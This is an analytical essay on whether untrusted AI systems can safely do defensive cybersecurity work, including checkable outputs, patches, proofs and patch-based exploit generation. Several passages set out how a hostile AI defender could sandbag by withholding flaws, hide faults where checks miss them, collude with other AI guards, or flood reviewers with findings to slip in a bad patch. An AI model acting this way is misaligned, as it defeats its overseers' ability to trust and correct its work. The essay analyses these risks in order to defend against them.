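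US airport screening shows how long an institution can depend on a protective system that fails its tests. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests in which government investigators posed as passengers. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, was not surprised because its own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Fortune (2017) cited an ABC News source who put the failure rate in a new round of tests at around 80%. *TSA Covert Testing*, a 2019 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the TSA used the results to help address weaknesses but had made only limited efforts to put fixes in place.

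The detailed results are classified, so the percentages come from leaks. They also measure performance against skilled testers rather than the share of real weapons that get through, and screening may deter people even when it would not catch them. But nearly all passengers carry nothing dangerous, so on an ordinary day a checkpoint that misses most weapons looks much like one that misses none. A hospital that faces a serious attack once every few years would learn just as little about its defences from the days between attacks.

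### Barak and Edelman's proposal and Christiano's reply

Some people hope to contain dangerous AI systems by using other AI systems as guards. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that safety researchers had concentrated on alignment and neglected prevention and deterrence. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program that people can judge on its own merits. They argue that better information processing helps less with plans that span years, because the world is too unpredictable. A malicious AI with long-term plans would therefore face people with powerful short-term AIs, which could monitor other systems, harden software against hacking and make mathematically verified software much more widely used.

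Christiano replied that they were underestimating how hard prevention would be. If AI systems become superhuman even at short tasks, people will need AI help to contain other AIs. And if misalignment is widespread, the systems assigned to defend people may join the ones they are supposed to contain. A society can usually rely on most of its members to oppose a murderer, but in the world Christiano describes, AIs do nearly all the work and none of them cares whether humans flourish.

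This worry is more plausible for failures of omission, because each defender could leave one flaw out of a report without attacking anyone or agreeing on a plan.

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that short-term systems would have no reason to join a takeover. A scanner whose only goal is to do well on today's program would gain nothing from a takeover next year. Christiano described two ways that training on short tasks might still leave a system with long-term goals. If overseers discover tampering late and train against it, they may teach the system to avoid only the tampering they would eventually notice. Or a system that already has a long-term goal may perform well in training to keep that goal from being changed. He guessed that the first had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem, and the second a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resisted simple fixes.

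One of the essay's two authors answered that their argument would fail only if deceptive misalignment happened all the time, since people could otherwise use the unaffected systems. Christiano agreed that inconsistent misalignment would be much less dangerous, but doubted that people could tell which systems were unaffected. Barak conceded that deterrence was very problematic, but maintained that prevention might work. Christiano granted that in cybersecurity, defenders might plausibly win even against much more capable attackers. He put the overall risk at 10–20%, so the two sides were closer than the argument might suggest.

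Later experiments support parts of both positions. As Barak and Edelman would predict, nobody has caught a deployed defender sandbagging as part of a long-term plan. But Taylor and colleagues' contest supports Christiano's doubt about telling good systems from bad. Astra also shows that a whole generation of copies can hold back on protective work without a plot or a long-term goal.

### Ways of guarding against silence

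Testers can plant flaws in the software and count how many the AI reports. If it finds all of 300 planted flaws, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws like those. This test is good at detecting inability and carelessness, but it detects sandbagging only if the AI cannot tell the planted flaws from real ones and the testers plant flaws they could not have found themselves. A test with only easy flaws would have given Finke's scanner a score of about 93%. For harder examples, testers can use flaws that outside researchers have discovered but not yet published. OpenAI's method of presenting the same task in two different ways can also expose a gap that ordinary monitoring misses, but only if the testers guess which change in presentation matters.

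Several unrelated models can scan the same code. If one reports a flaw that another left out, engineers can test whether the flaw is real. If it is, they know the other model left out a real flaw, though not why. They learn much less when no model reports anything, because models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions. The models might also share Astra's caution, or be misaligned in the way Christiano fears. Using an older, more trusted model does not solve this, since it may be too weak to find the flaws. The weak model in Finke and colleagues' study found only about 8% of the hard flaws.

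Independent defences, such as offline records and a separate security team, limit the damage even if nobody discovers that the AI has failed. They reveal the failure only when they catch something the AI missed. With these defences, the hospital in the example could use a defender it barely trusted and still face no more than its original 10% risk, as long as the AI could not switch them off. But the hospital would have to keep paying for them, so it would lose much of the saving that made the AI attractive. It would also have to check that they still worked. After the 2015 airport tests, The Washington Times (2015) quoted the inspector general, John Roth, as saying that his team had "found layers of security simply missing".

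## Which defensive outputs can be checked

Planted flaws and independent defences help the hospital use an AI defender it doesn't trust. For some jobs, it's simpler to ignore the defender's motives and check its work. The second argument for the features version is that an untrusted worker can safely do checkable work. A hostile AI may write the same good patch, word for word, as a loyal engineer, and the hospital then has no reason to refuse it.

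In the inequality p × H < B, H is the harm that remains after any checks. If a check stops nine in ten harmful outputs, and the ones it misses are no worse than the rest, it cuts H tenfold. The hospital could then accept a system ten times as likely to work against it, although the resources used for checking reduce B. The check has to stop nine in ten of the harmful outputs that a hostile system would produce, and these may be much harder to catch than ordinary mistakes.

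### One demonstration or every case

One demonstration is enough to prove that a program has a flaw, but proving that no flaw remains means ruling one out for every input the program could receive. Even a program that reads a single 16-byte message can receive about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different ones, and a computer trying a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years to get through them. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* applies this contrast to attackers, who have to show that some vulnerability exists, and defenders, who have to show that none does. The contrast also explains why engineers can confirm some defensive work in minutes but can never fully confirm other work by testing.

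### Bug reports

The easiest output to check is a bug report that includes an input which triggers the flaw. An engineer can run the input on an isolated copy of the program and see whether the flaw appears. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, said that when a report comes with a real exploit, "that's basically job done for an engineer". A reporter gains little by inventing a flaw, because the test won't reproduce it. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, describes an invented report that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session.

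After a crash, the engineer still has to work out whether an outsider could reach the flaw, how much damage it would do and whether someone has already reported it. In a sample of 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner, testers judged that 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports worse results for Stenberg, who had analysed 34 Anthropic reports, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The difference may be partly because people have already examined curl's code unusually closely.

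The extra judgment takes time. When the security company Forescout studied networking software, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80 more, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidate vulnerabilities, spending an average of about 15 minutes validating each candidate. That is manageable, and an error usually wastes a few hours of work instead of harming patients.

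### Patches and the AI Cyber Challenge

A patch is harder to check because it has to block every input that could exploit the flaw while leaving the rest of the program working as before, and testing can cover only a sample of cases.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, was the largest public trial of automated patching. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, in which the organisers had placed 63 flaws, mostly modelled on past ones. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, six for a patch, and one for judging whether another tool's warning was real. It could also link its findings about a flaw into a single report, which gained up to seven points if correct and lost up to seven if not.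 The organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. They tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team, so a system could not pass by blocking only the one input it knew about.

ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the competition, reports in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43. They therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all 63, though DARPA describes the 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that were patched. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. The agencies first counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

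The organisers put the cost at about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including an input that triggers a vulnerability or a judgement on whether a warning is correct, so $152 is not the price of a patch. Its spending total covers computing and language models. A hospital would also have to pay someone to read the patches.

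Zhang and colleagues measured what expert review adds to automatic checks. They gave two coding agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still built, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then examined every patch that passed.

| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Wrong on expert review | Cost of the AI | Expert time |
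|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | $120 | one person-week |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | $222 | one person-week |

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on an endless loop instead of fixing it. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. One changed the links inside an archive when it should only have checked them, and another introduced a memory leak. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a 40-hour week of review would cost $4,000, more than thirty times what Claude Code cost to run.

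The researchers chose models that matched what competitors could use in 2025, so newer models may do better. The best competition systems already did better, with the two highest-scoring teams producing correct patches 84% and 79% of the time. A third team's patches were all correct, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering, including five minutes of testing each patched program with automatically generated inputs.

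The number of patches counted as wrong also depends on the standard. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), three volunteers reviewed patches from several repair tools. Older tools that make small changes to the code each produced 20 to 27 patches that passed the tests, of which 15 to 22 were incorrect. One patch blocked the known attack, but the reviewers rejected it because it was not equivalent to the developer's own repair. A hospital under attack might still accept such a patch as a temporary fix.

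Work from 2026 has not removed the need for review. *EviRepair* (2026), which presents a newer repair system, warns that a patch that succeeds on its benchmarks may not close every path to an exploit. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that a patch can pass a test and still add a different vulnerability. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now sells an agent that reruns its flaw detectors and the project's own tests on each patch it writes. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026), a GitHub vice-president says the company is responsible for the quality of its suggestions, while customers decide what to install.

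AI reviewers can take over some of the reading. GitHub tested them on 219 proposed code changes. Two models from different companies, at $3 a review, caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement using one model. If the pair caught hostile patches at the same rate, it would cut H to about a third, which is useful but wouldn't make an untrusted system safe to run on a hospital's network.

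### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can establish that a claim holds in every case without testing each one. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. They or an AI then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Writing the proof may take years, but checking it may take hours, and the checker would reject a false proof submitted by a hostile AI. The untrusted-worker argument therefore works best for this kind of output.

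The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported a proof that the core's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. AI systems that wrote proofs with little human labour could make such proofs practical for far more software, and nobody would have to trust the systems to write them honestly.

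However, the proof covers only the specification and depends on stated assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the compiler (which turns readable source code into machine instructions) were correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors. A proof that only logged-in staff can change a prescription at the hospital would stay valid even if the password-reset page gave a staff login to anyone who asked, because the specification doesn't cover how people obtain logins.

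In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested and reviewed three verified systems for such gaps, each of them a system that keeps several computers working together. The researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results, and some undermined the proofs' guarantees. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, so proof had worked well within its limits, but users would still have suffered the crashes.

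An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, but people need to write the specification, or at least understand it fully. If the AI writes both, it could prove something true that doesn't protect the hospital. A specification for a small component may be short enough for a careful engineer to read in a day, but nobody has a complete specification of what it means for the whole hospital to be secure.

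### Detection rules and all-clears

A detection rule specifies when a monitoring program should raise an alarm, such as when an office computer suddenly encrypts thousands of files. To check a rule, engineers replay recordings of known attacks and of ordinary days, then count the missed attacks and the false alarms. This takes little work if good recordings are available, but even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a hospital's computers log ten million events a day, a rule that wrongly flags one event in 100,000 will raise 100 false alarms daily.

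The recordings also can't show that the rule will catch a variation nobody has recorded. An untrusted author could add an exception for a particular backup program. This would improve the rule's test results by removing many of the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker disguised as that program go unnoticed.

An all-clear, such as "this software has no serious flaws", gives the engineers nothing to run. To check it, they would have to repeat the search, and even then they would learn only that a second search had found nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* notes, in its account of OpenSSL's work, that showing that something cannot be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

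In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers sent the teams 13 warnings, of which five were false. Three teams mainly tried to match each warning to an input that triggered the flaw. They could confirm a warning this way but had no way to reject one, and one team confirmed two of the false warnings. Teams that asked a language model to judge could answer every time, but one team got only ten of the 13 right and another got only nine.

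Defenders can sometimes claim only that outsiders cannot reach some code, rather than that the code has no flaws. This narrower claim is usually easier to check, and cutting off access protects against all the code's unknown flaws at once. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic looked for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether its settings allowed that code to run. The developers changed this.

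### Vaccines and materials

People can test a vaccine without trusting its designer, as they can with Buterin's air filter. Engineers can test a filter within a day by blowing particles through it and measuring what comes out. A vaccine usually needs years of trials, first in animals and then in progressively larger groups of people, partly because the test itself could do harm.

Trials are poor at detecting rare harm. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular serious reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 5,000 people would have it. A country that then vaccinated 50 million people could still see nearly 10,000 cases. In 1999, the manufacturer of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it after researchers linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Trials of two later vaccines against the same virus each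 enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

Harm that appears late is also difficult to catch. A filter can pass every test when new and shed harmful fibres after five years, although engineers can use heat and humidity to speed up ageing in tests. A hostile AI would aim for rare or late harm, but it would have to predict the effect accurately without running its own trials, and early systems may not be able to do that. Checks on vaccines are fairly strong, but they could take up the whole six to eighteen months Cotra expects people to have.

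### Faults that someone has hidden

Most of this evidence concerns accidental faults. A hostile worker can study the check and put a fault where the check won't detect it, much as a sandbagging scanner can report the flaws its overseers would find and withhold the rest.

Ken Thompson described an extreme case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. They also make it add both alterations to any new version of the compiler it translates. They can then delete every trace from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, but every new version of the compiler built with the altered one will contain the same alterations.

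David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure that rebuilds the compiler with a second, independent one and compares the results. It works unless both compilers carry the same alteration. Thompson's argument matters here because an AI defender might also maintain the compilers, tests and detectors that engineers use to check its patches. Engineers could then no longer check the patches without trusting the AI that wrote them.

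In 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan nearly placed a backdoor, a hidden way in, on a large number of computers through XZ Utils, a data-compression tool included in many Linux systems. The contributor had done useful work on the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. They hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data and put a script that activated it in the release package, but not in the public source code that reviewers would normally read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems. According to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025), open-source communities had traditionally assumed that all contributors were benevolent.

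Jia Tan's earlier contributions were probably good evidence of skill but very poor evidence of intent. Reviewers could have blocked this route by building the release themselves from the public source and comparing it with the package. They would still have had to examine the test files, which people cannot easily read. The hospital could likewise require an AI's patches to be short, written in readable code and free of unexplained data. These rules would make faults harder to hide, but they would also rule out some good patches.

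### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Even a reliable check is useful only if someone has time to do it. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Over twelve months, a little over 400 reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg says each report to curl takes hours to days. If each OpenSSL report took half a day, 70 a month would occupy nearly two full-time engineers, not counting time spent on repairs.

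Anthropic's own programme for finding flaws in open-source software has the same problem on a larger scale. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. That share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, has an earlier copy of the figures.

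| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and patches come after reports. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in the public records. His count may be low partly because Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends.

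Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers request reports that no person has reviewed. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft had researchers check findings first. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes their pilot, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), seven researchers confirmed the flaws and proposed repairs, spending an average of about two days on each project. By mid-November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. The six projects were funded and had joined a pilot, so they are not a fair sample of open-source software, but checked reports with proposed repairs leave maintainers less work.

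When outputs arrive faster than people can check them, the hospital can leave some unused, which reduces B, or install some unchecked, which raises H. A hostile system could exploit this by submitting one bad patch among several hundred genuine but minor findings. The findings would fill the engineers' week, and the bad patch might then get five minutes of attention instead of an hour. Limiting how many findings arrive at once would help. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement on a pace each project can sustain before it sends large numbers of findings. But a hospital that accepts only as many patches as its engineers can read will leave known flaws open for longer, and attackers with similar AI systems may find them before they are patched.

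## Whether any task is defensive in itself

A software patch is about the plainest example of a defensive product, but it can also help attackers. Once a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out what was wrong. A hospital that hasn't installed the patch yet then becomes easier to attack. So it isn't obvious what the word "defensive" describes. It has at least three possible meanings, each with its own test.

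- On the task reading, the work itself is defensive. To test this, imagine an observer who sees every step but doesn't know the purpose. The work passes if the observer could tell it apart from preparations for an attack.
- On the product reading, the thing that the work produces is defensive. To test this, imagine giving the finished product to an attacker. It passes if it would not help them do harm.
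- On the use reading, the word describes who uses the product and when. To test this, keep the product the same and change its owner or the date. If it protected people before the change and endangers them afterwards, only the use was defensive.

The purpose version of the claim is true only if the task reading or the product reading is right, because overseers have to decide whether to trust an AI with a job before anyone knows who will end up with the result.

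### What attackers learn from a patch

Hackers were comparing patched and unpatched programs by hand long before AI could help them. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do part of the work. Their running example is a program that receives a number, adds two if it is even or three if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program can only store numbers up to 4,294,967,295, after which the count wraps round to zero. Each of the three largest inputs therefore makes it reserve almost no memory, and it may then overwrite data it should leave alone. The patch adds one line, which rejects any input that is not smaller than the resulting sum. Someone who reads that line can work out the three bad inputs immediately, whereas finding one by random guessing would take about a billion attempts.

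Their system looked for added checks like this one and calculated inputs that would fail them. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of computers even to check for a new Windows patch, so Brumley and colleagues argued that people should regard anyone who already had the patch as "armed with an exploit". A sceptical reply, Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), pointed out that the system had not produced working exploits. Many of the steps between triggering a flaw and taking over a computer still needed an expert.

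Language models can now do many of those steps. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several of Anthropic's models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. The most capable, Claude Mythos Preview, turned 14 into inputs that crashed the unpatched version, and eight into exploits that ran code of the attacker's choosing. The first exploit took just under an hour. The model also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the average cost was about $2,000 per exploit. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the Firefox tests used the browser's script engine instead of the whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find victims, reach them and avoid detection.

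Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before releasing them to users. For these 18 patches, the median gap was 19 days. During that gap, a patch protects hardly anyone, but attackers can already read it.

One attacker has used this approach on a large scale. PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. According to GreyNoise (2026), a company that tracks attacks across the internet, the attacker downloaded the advisory four days later, along with the software versions from before and after the patch. With the help of AI, the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in under four hours, then broke into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Eight of the installations were in health or social care. The attacker had also searched for published exploits, so the patch may not have been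 the only clue. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain control of the wider network at only 12 organisations. Installing the patch within the first four days would have protected an organisation from this exploit.

A system called exploit_agent uses several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, draft an exploit and run it. It repeats this routine without waiting for a person to approve each step. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the system, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The server also held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that any of the system's exploits was used to steal it. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, the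 group's chief analyst, as saying that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and at a larger scale.

Publishing a patch is usually still the right decision. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install a patch at a steady rate over T days, and attackers have a working exploit e days after publication. If we count one unprotected hospital for one day as a hospital-day,

exposure = 1,000 × (T − e)² / 2T

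If the hospitals take ten days to install the patch (T) and attackers take five days to develop an exploit, exposure is 1,250 hospital-days. If attackers need only half a day, it rises to about 4,500. If the hospitals then cut their installation time to two days, it falls to about 560. If there were no patch and attackers found the flaw themselves, all 1,000 hospitals would be open to attack every day, and exposure would pass 4,500 hospital-days before the end of the fifth day. The patch does more harm than good only if attackers would probably never have found the flaw, or would have found it only after the hospitals had replaced the software. Hospitals can reduce exposure further by limiting access to the affected program until they have installed the patch. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* recommends agreeing on such restrictions in advance.

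The delay between a patch being published and users installing it lets a hostile AI do harm even with a correct patch. If the AI can publish its own work, it could put the fix into public source code weeks before the release, or release it on the evening before a long holiday. Engineers could review every line and find nothing wrong. They can prevent this by deciding for themselves when to publish, which takes little effort.

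The patch therefore fails the product test for as long as some computers lack it. It also does poorly on the task test, because the AI has to find and understand the flaw before it can repair it, much as an attacker would. An observer could be sure which job it was doing only once it started to change the code. Anthropic says the same capabilities make its models dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable for fixing software. With some security tools, an observer would never see a difference. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions by attackers who use AI frameworks for penetration testing. Penetration testers break into a network with its owner's permission to find the weak points, and the same steps are a crime without that permission.

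### Missile defence and the security dilemma

Interceptor missiles can make an attack more attractive, even though they only destroy weapons already on their way and give an attacker no information about anyone's weaknesses. Suppose two countries have 200 nuclear missiles each, and one of them builds interceptors that can stop 30. If the other country launches everything, 170 missiles get through and the interceptors have made little difference. But if the country with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 180 of its rival's missiles, the rival can fire back only 20, and the interceptors might stop them all. The interceptors therefore help their owner most when it strikes first, and a rival that understands this may feel pressure to launch early in a crisis.

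Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, although the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Supporters of missile defence reply that interceptors can also stop an accidental launch or an attack by a country with only a few missiles. They can add that no sane government would risk its cities on the chance of stopping all 20. Interceptors that protect a country's missile bases instead of its cities help its missiles survive a surprise attack, so its rival has less to gain from striking first.

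Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. They separate two questions that people often confuse: whether defending is easier than attacking, and whether states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. If states can tell the difference, a country that wants only to defend itself can arm without alarming its neighbours.

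Whether a weapon is defensive can depend as much on where it is as on what it is. Under agreements from 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Guns on those islands would have protected American bases, but also a fleet on its way to attack Japan. The Americans refused any limit on fortifying Hawaii, which was too far away for its defences to threaten Japan. Inspectors could see where a gun stood, but nobody watching an AI system search a program for flaws can see whether its findings will be used for defence or attack.

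### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some vaccine research fails the task and product tests more clearly than either patches or interceptors. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a human pandemic, which changes health agencies should look for in wild strains, and whether existing vaccines and drugs would work. An observer who saw only the laboratory work could not have ruled out a weapons programme. The viruses were also dangerous no matter who held them, because even a careful scientist could have an accident. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then supported publication of revised papers in 2012.

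People still disagree about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. But a sincere wish to protect people did not make the viruses safer to handle, and that counts against the purpose version. Much other vaccine work, such as designing a faster manufacturing process or analysing trial results, doesn't involve making a more dangerous pathogen. This is a reason to assign those jobs to an AI system separately instead of asking it to "prepare for the next pandemic".

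A finished vaccine does much better on the product test, since an attacker cannot use it to make anyone ill. But a government planning to release a disease could vaccinate its own population first. As with the interceptors, this protection would remove a reason not to attack, since the government would have less to fear from the disease spreading back.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, take something close to the use reading of AI in general. They argue that, with "some notable exceptions", whether an AI system serves offence or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. For example, AI that predicts protein shapes can help scientists discover treatments but could also help someone design a harmful agent. Their argument is persuasive for whole AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether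 a single job can be defensive in itself. A general-purpose model may be equally good at designing air filters and writing exploits, but an air filter would still be much less useful to an attacker than an exploit. Corsi and colleagues also define a defensive application as one that people have either designed or used for protection. Under that definition, a penetration-testing framework used by a criminal would be defensive by design but offensive by use.

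### The best candidates

Backups, air filters, protective clothing and memory-safe rewriting come closer to being defensive in themselves. Memory-safe rewriting means translating a program into a language, such as Rust, that prevents most errors where a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't. The table applies the three tests to these and the earlier examples.

| Product | Could the work pass for attack preparations? | Would the product help an attacker? | What keeps its use defensive? |
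|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes, until someone changes the code | Yes, by showing where the flaw was | People install it before an exploit exists |
| Interceptor | Partly, since it is also a guided missile | Yes, by weakening retaliation | Its owner does not strike first |
| Altered virus | Yes | Yes | It never leaves the laboratory |
| Backup | Partly, since thieves also copy everything | Yes, if they can read it | Only the owner can open it |
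| Air filter or protective clothing | No | A little, by protecting the attacker | Potential victims have it too |
| Memory-safe rewrite | Mostly not | Very little | People use it in place of the old program |

The candidate tasks change only their owner's building, body or computers, and they work without anyone having to identify an attacker or find a particular weakness. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. A rewrite can remove hundreds of undiscovered flaws, so the same comparison leaves the attacker with far more code to search and no single line to start from. Xiao and colleagues recommend such rewrites as a more durable response to their results than faster patching.

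Each candidate has exceptions. A backup contains the data an attacker would want to steal, and the PaperCut attacker's tools included several aimed at Veeam, a widely used backup program, although GreyNoise did not see all the tools in use. Body armour protects criminals as well as police. In 1997, two bank robbers in Los Angeles wore enough of it to hold off officers armed with pistols for most of an hour. Xiao and colleagues accept that memory-safe languages cannot block every route of attack. A program rewritten in one can still let the wrong person change a prescription, and anyone who keeps running the old version gets no protection. Attackers can use these languages too, and several of the PaperCut attacker's own programs were written in Rust.

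Filters and protective clothing could help an attacker mainly by protecting him from his own weapon, and this advantage shrinks as more people have them. Someone who planned to release a pathogen would gain from being the only person in the city with good air filtration, but would gain nothing if every building had it. This supports Buterin's preference for protective technology that anyone can copy. Giving missile interceptors to both sides, by contrast, could weaken each side's ability to retaliate and so give each more to gain from striking first.

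### How much of the purpose version survives

The earlier condition for handing over a job, p × H < B, left out the harm that attackers can do with honest work. Let M be the expected cost of that harm. It arises even if the AI is perfectly aligned, so overseers should subtract it from the gain:

p < (B − M) / H

In the original example, with B at $1 million and H at $100 million, p could be as high as 1 in 100. An air filter with those figures would have almost the same limit, because its M is close to zero. If publishing a patch caused an expected $400,000 of damage through attacks on hospitals that were slow to install it, the limit would fall to about 1 in 170. If M were larger than B, nobody should release the product, however trustworthy its author.

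A product that is of little use to attackers can therefore justify a somewhat lower alignment requirement. This is the only part of the purpose version that is correct, and it depends on the product rather than the aim of the work. Offence-capable work can justify the same reduction, since an exploit that researchers test in a sealed laboratory and then delete also has an M close to zero.

M also doesn't measure the risk of sabotage. The product test assumes that the product is what its maker says it is, but a memory-safe login program could still contain a secret password like the one in Thompson's example. If every hospital installed that program, H would be enormous, so the AI that rewrote it may need to be better aligned than the AI that wrote the sealed exploit.

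## Whether defending a system requires an attacker's understanding of it

The hospital could worry much less about its AI defender's motives if the defender didn't know how to attack anything. A hostile system can't take over the pharmacy computers if it lacks the skill, so H would be smaller however badly aligned the system was. This may be hard to arrange, since an AI has to understand a flaw before it can patch it. But patching is only one kind of defence, and exploiting a flaw takes more than understanding it.

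### The symmetry thesis

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people cannot separate offensive skills from defensive ones. It claims that a defender must be able to do all the damage that an attacker could do, starting with the same resources. The defender may need more or less of a particular skill than the attacker, and may also need skills that the attacker doesn't, such as tracking suspects. The essay concludes that people cannot use weak AI to defend against strong AI.

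Attackers and defenders need the same background knowledge. Hackers and security staff have to understand programming, operating systems and how flaws arise, which is why a reformed hacker can find work in security. Both sides also have to search for flaws, because a defender who waits for attackers to reveal one may not survive the first attack. Even a conflict that is asymmetric overall can include encounters in which both sides need the same skills. An occupying army and a guerrilla force use very different strategies, but soldiers on both sides need to shoot well when they meet.

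A defender may need to find almost every flaw in its system. Suppose the hospital's software has 100 flaws. The hospital's scanner has a 95% chance of finding each one, and an attacker independently has a 50% chance. For any given flaw, there is a 2.5% chance that the attacker finds it and the hospital doesn't. Across all 100, the attacker has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that the hospital missed. To reduce that chance to about 5%, the hospital's scanner would have to find 99.9% of the flaws. If both sides use the same scanner and it always misses the same flaws, the hospital only has to search first. A defender therefore needs to search at least as well as its attackers, but this doesn't show that it needs to exploit what it finds.

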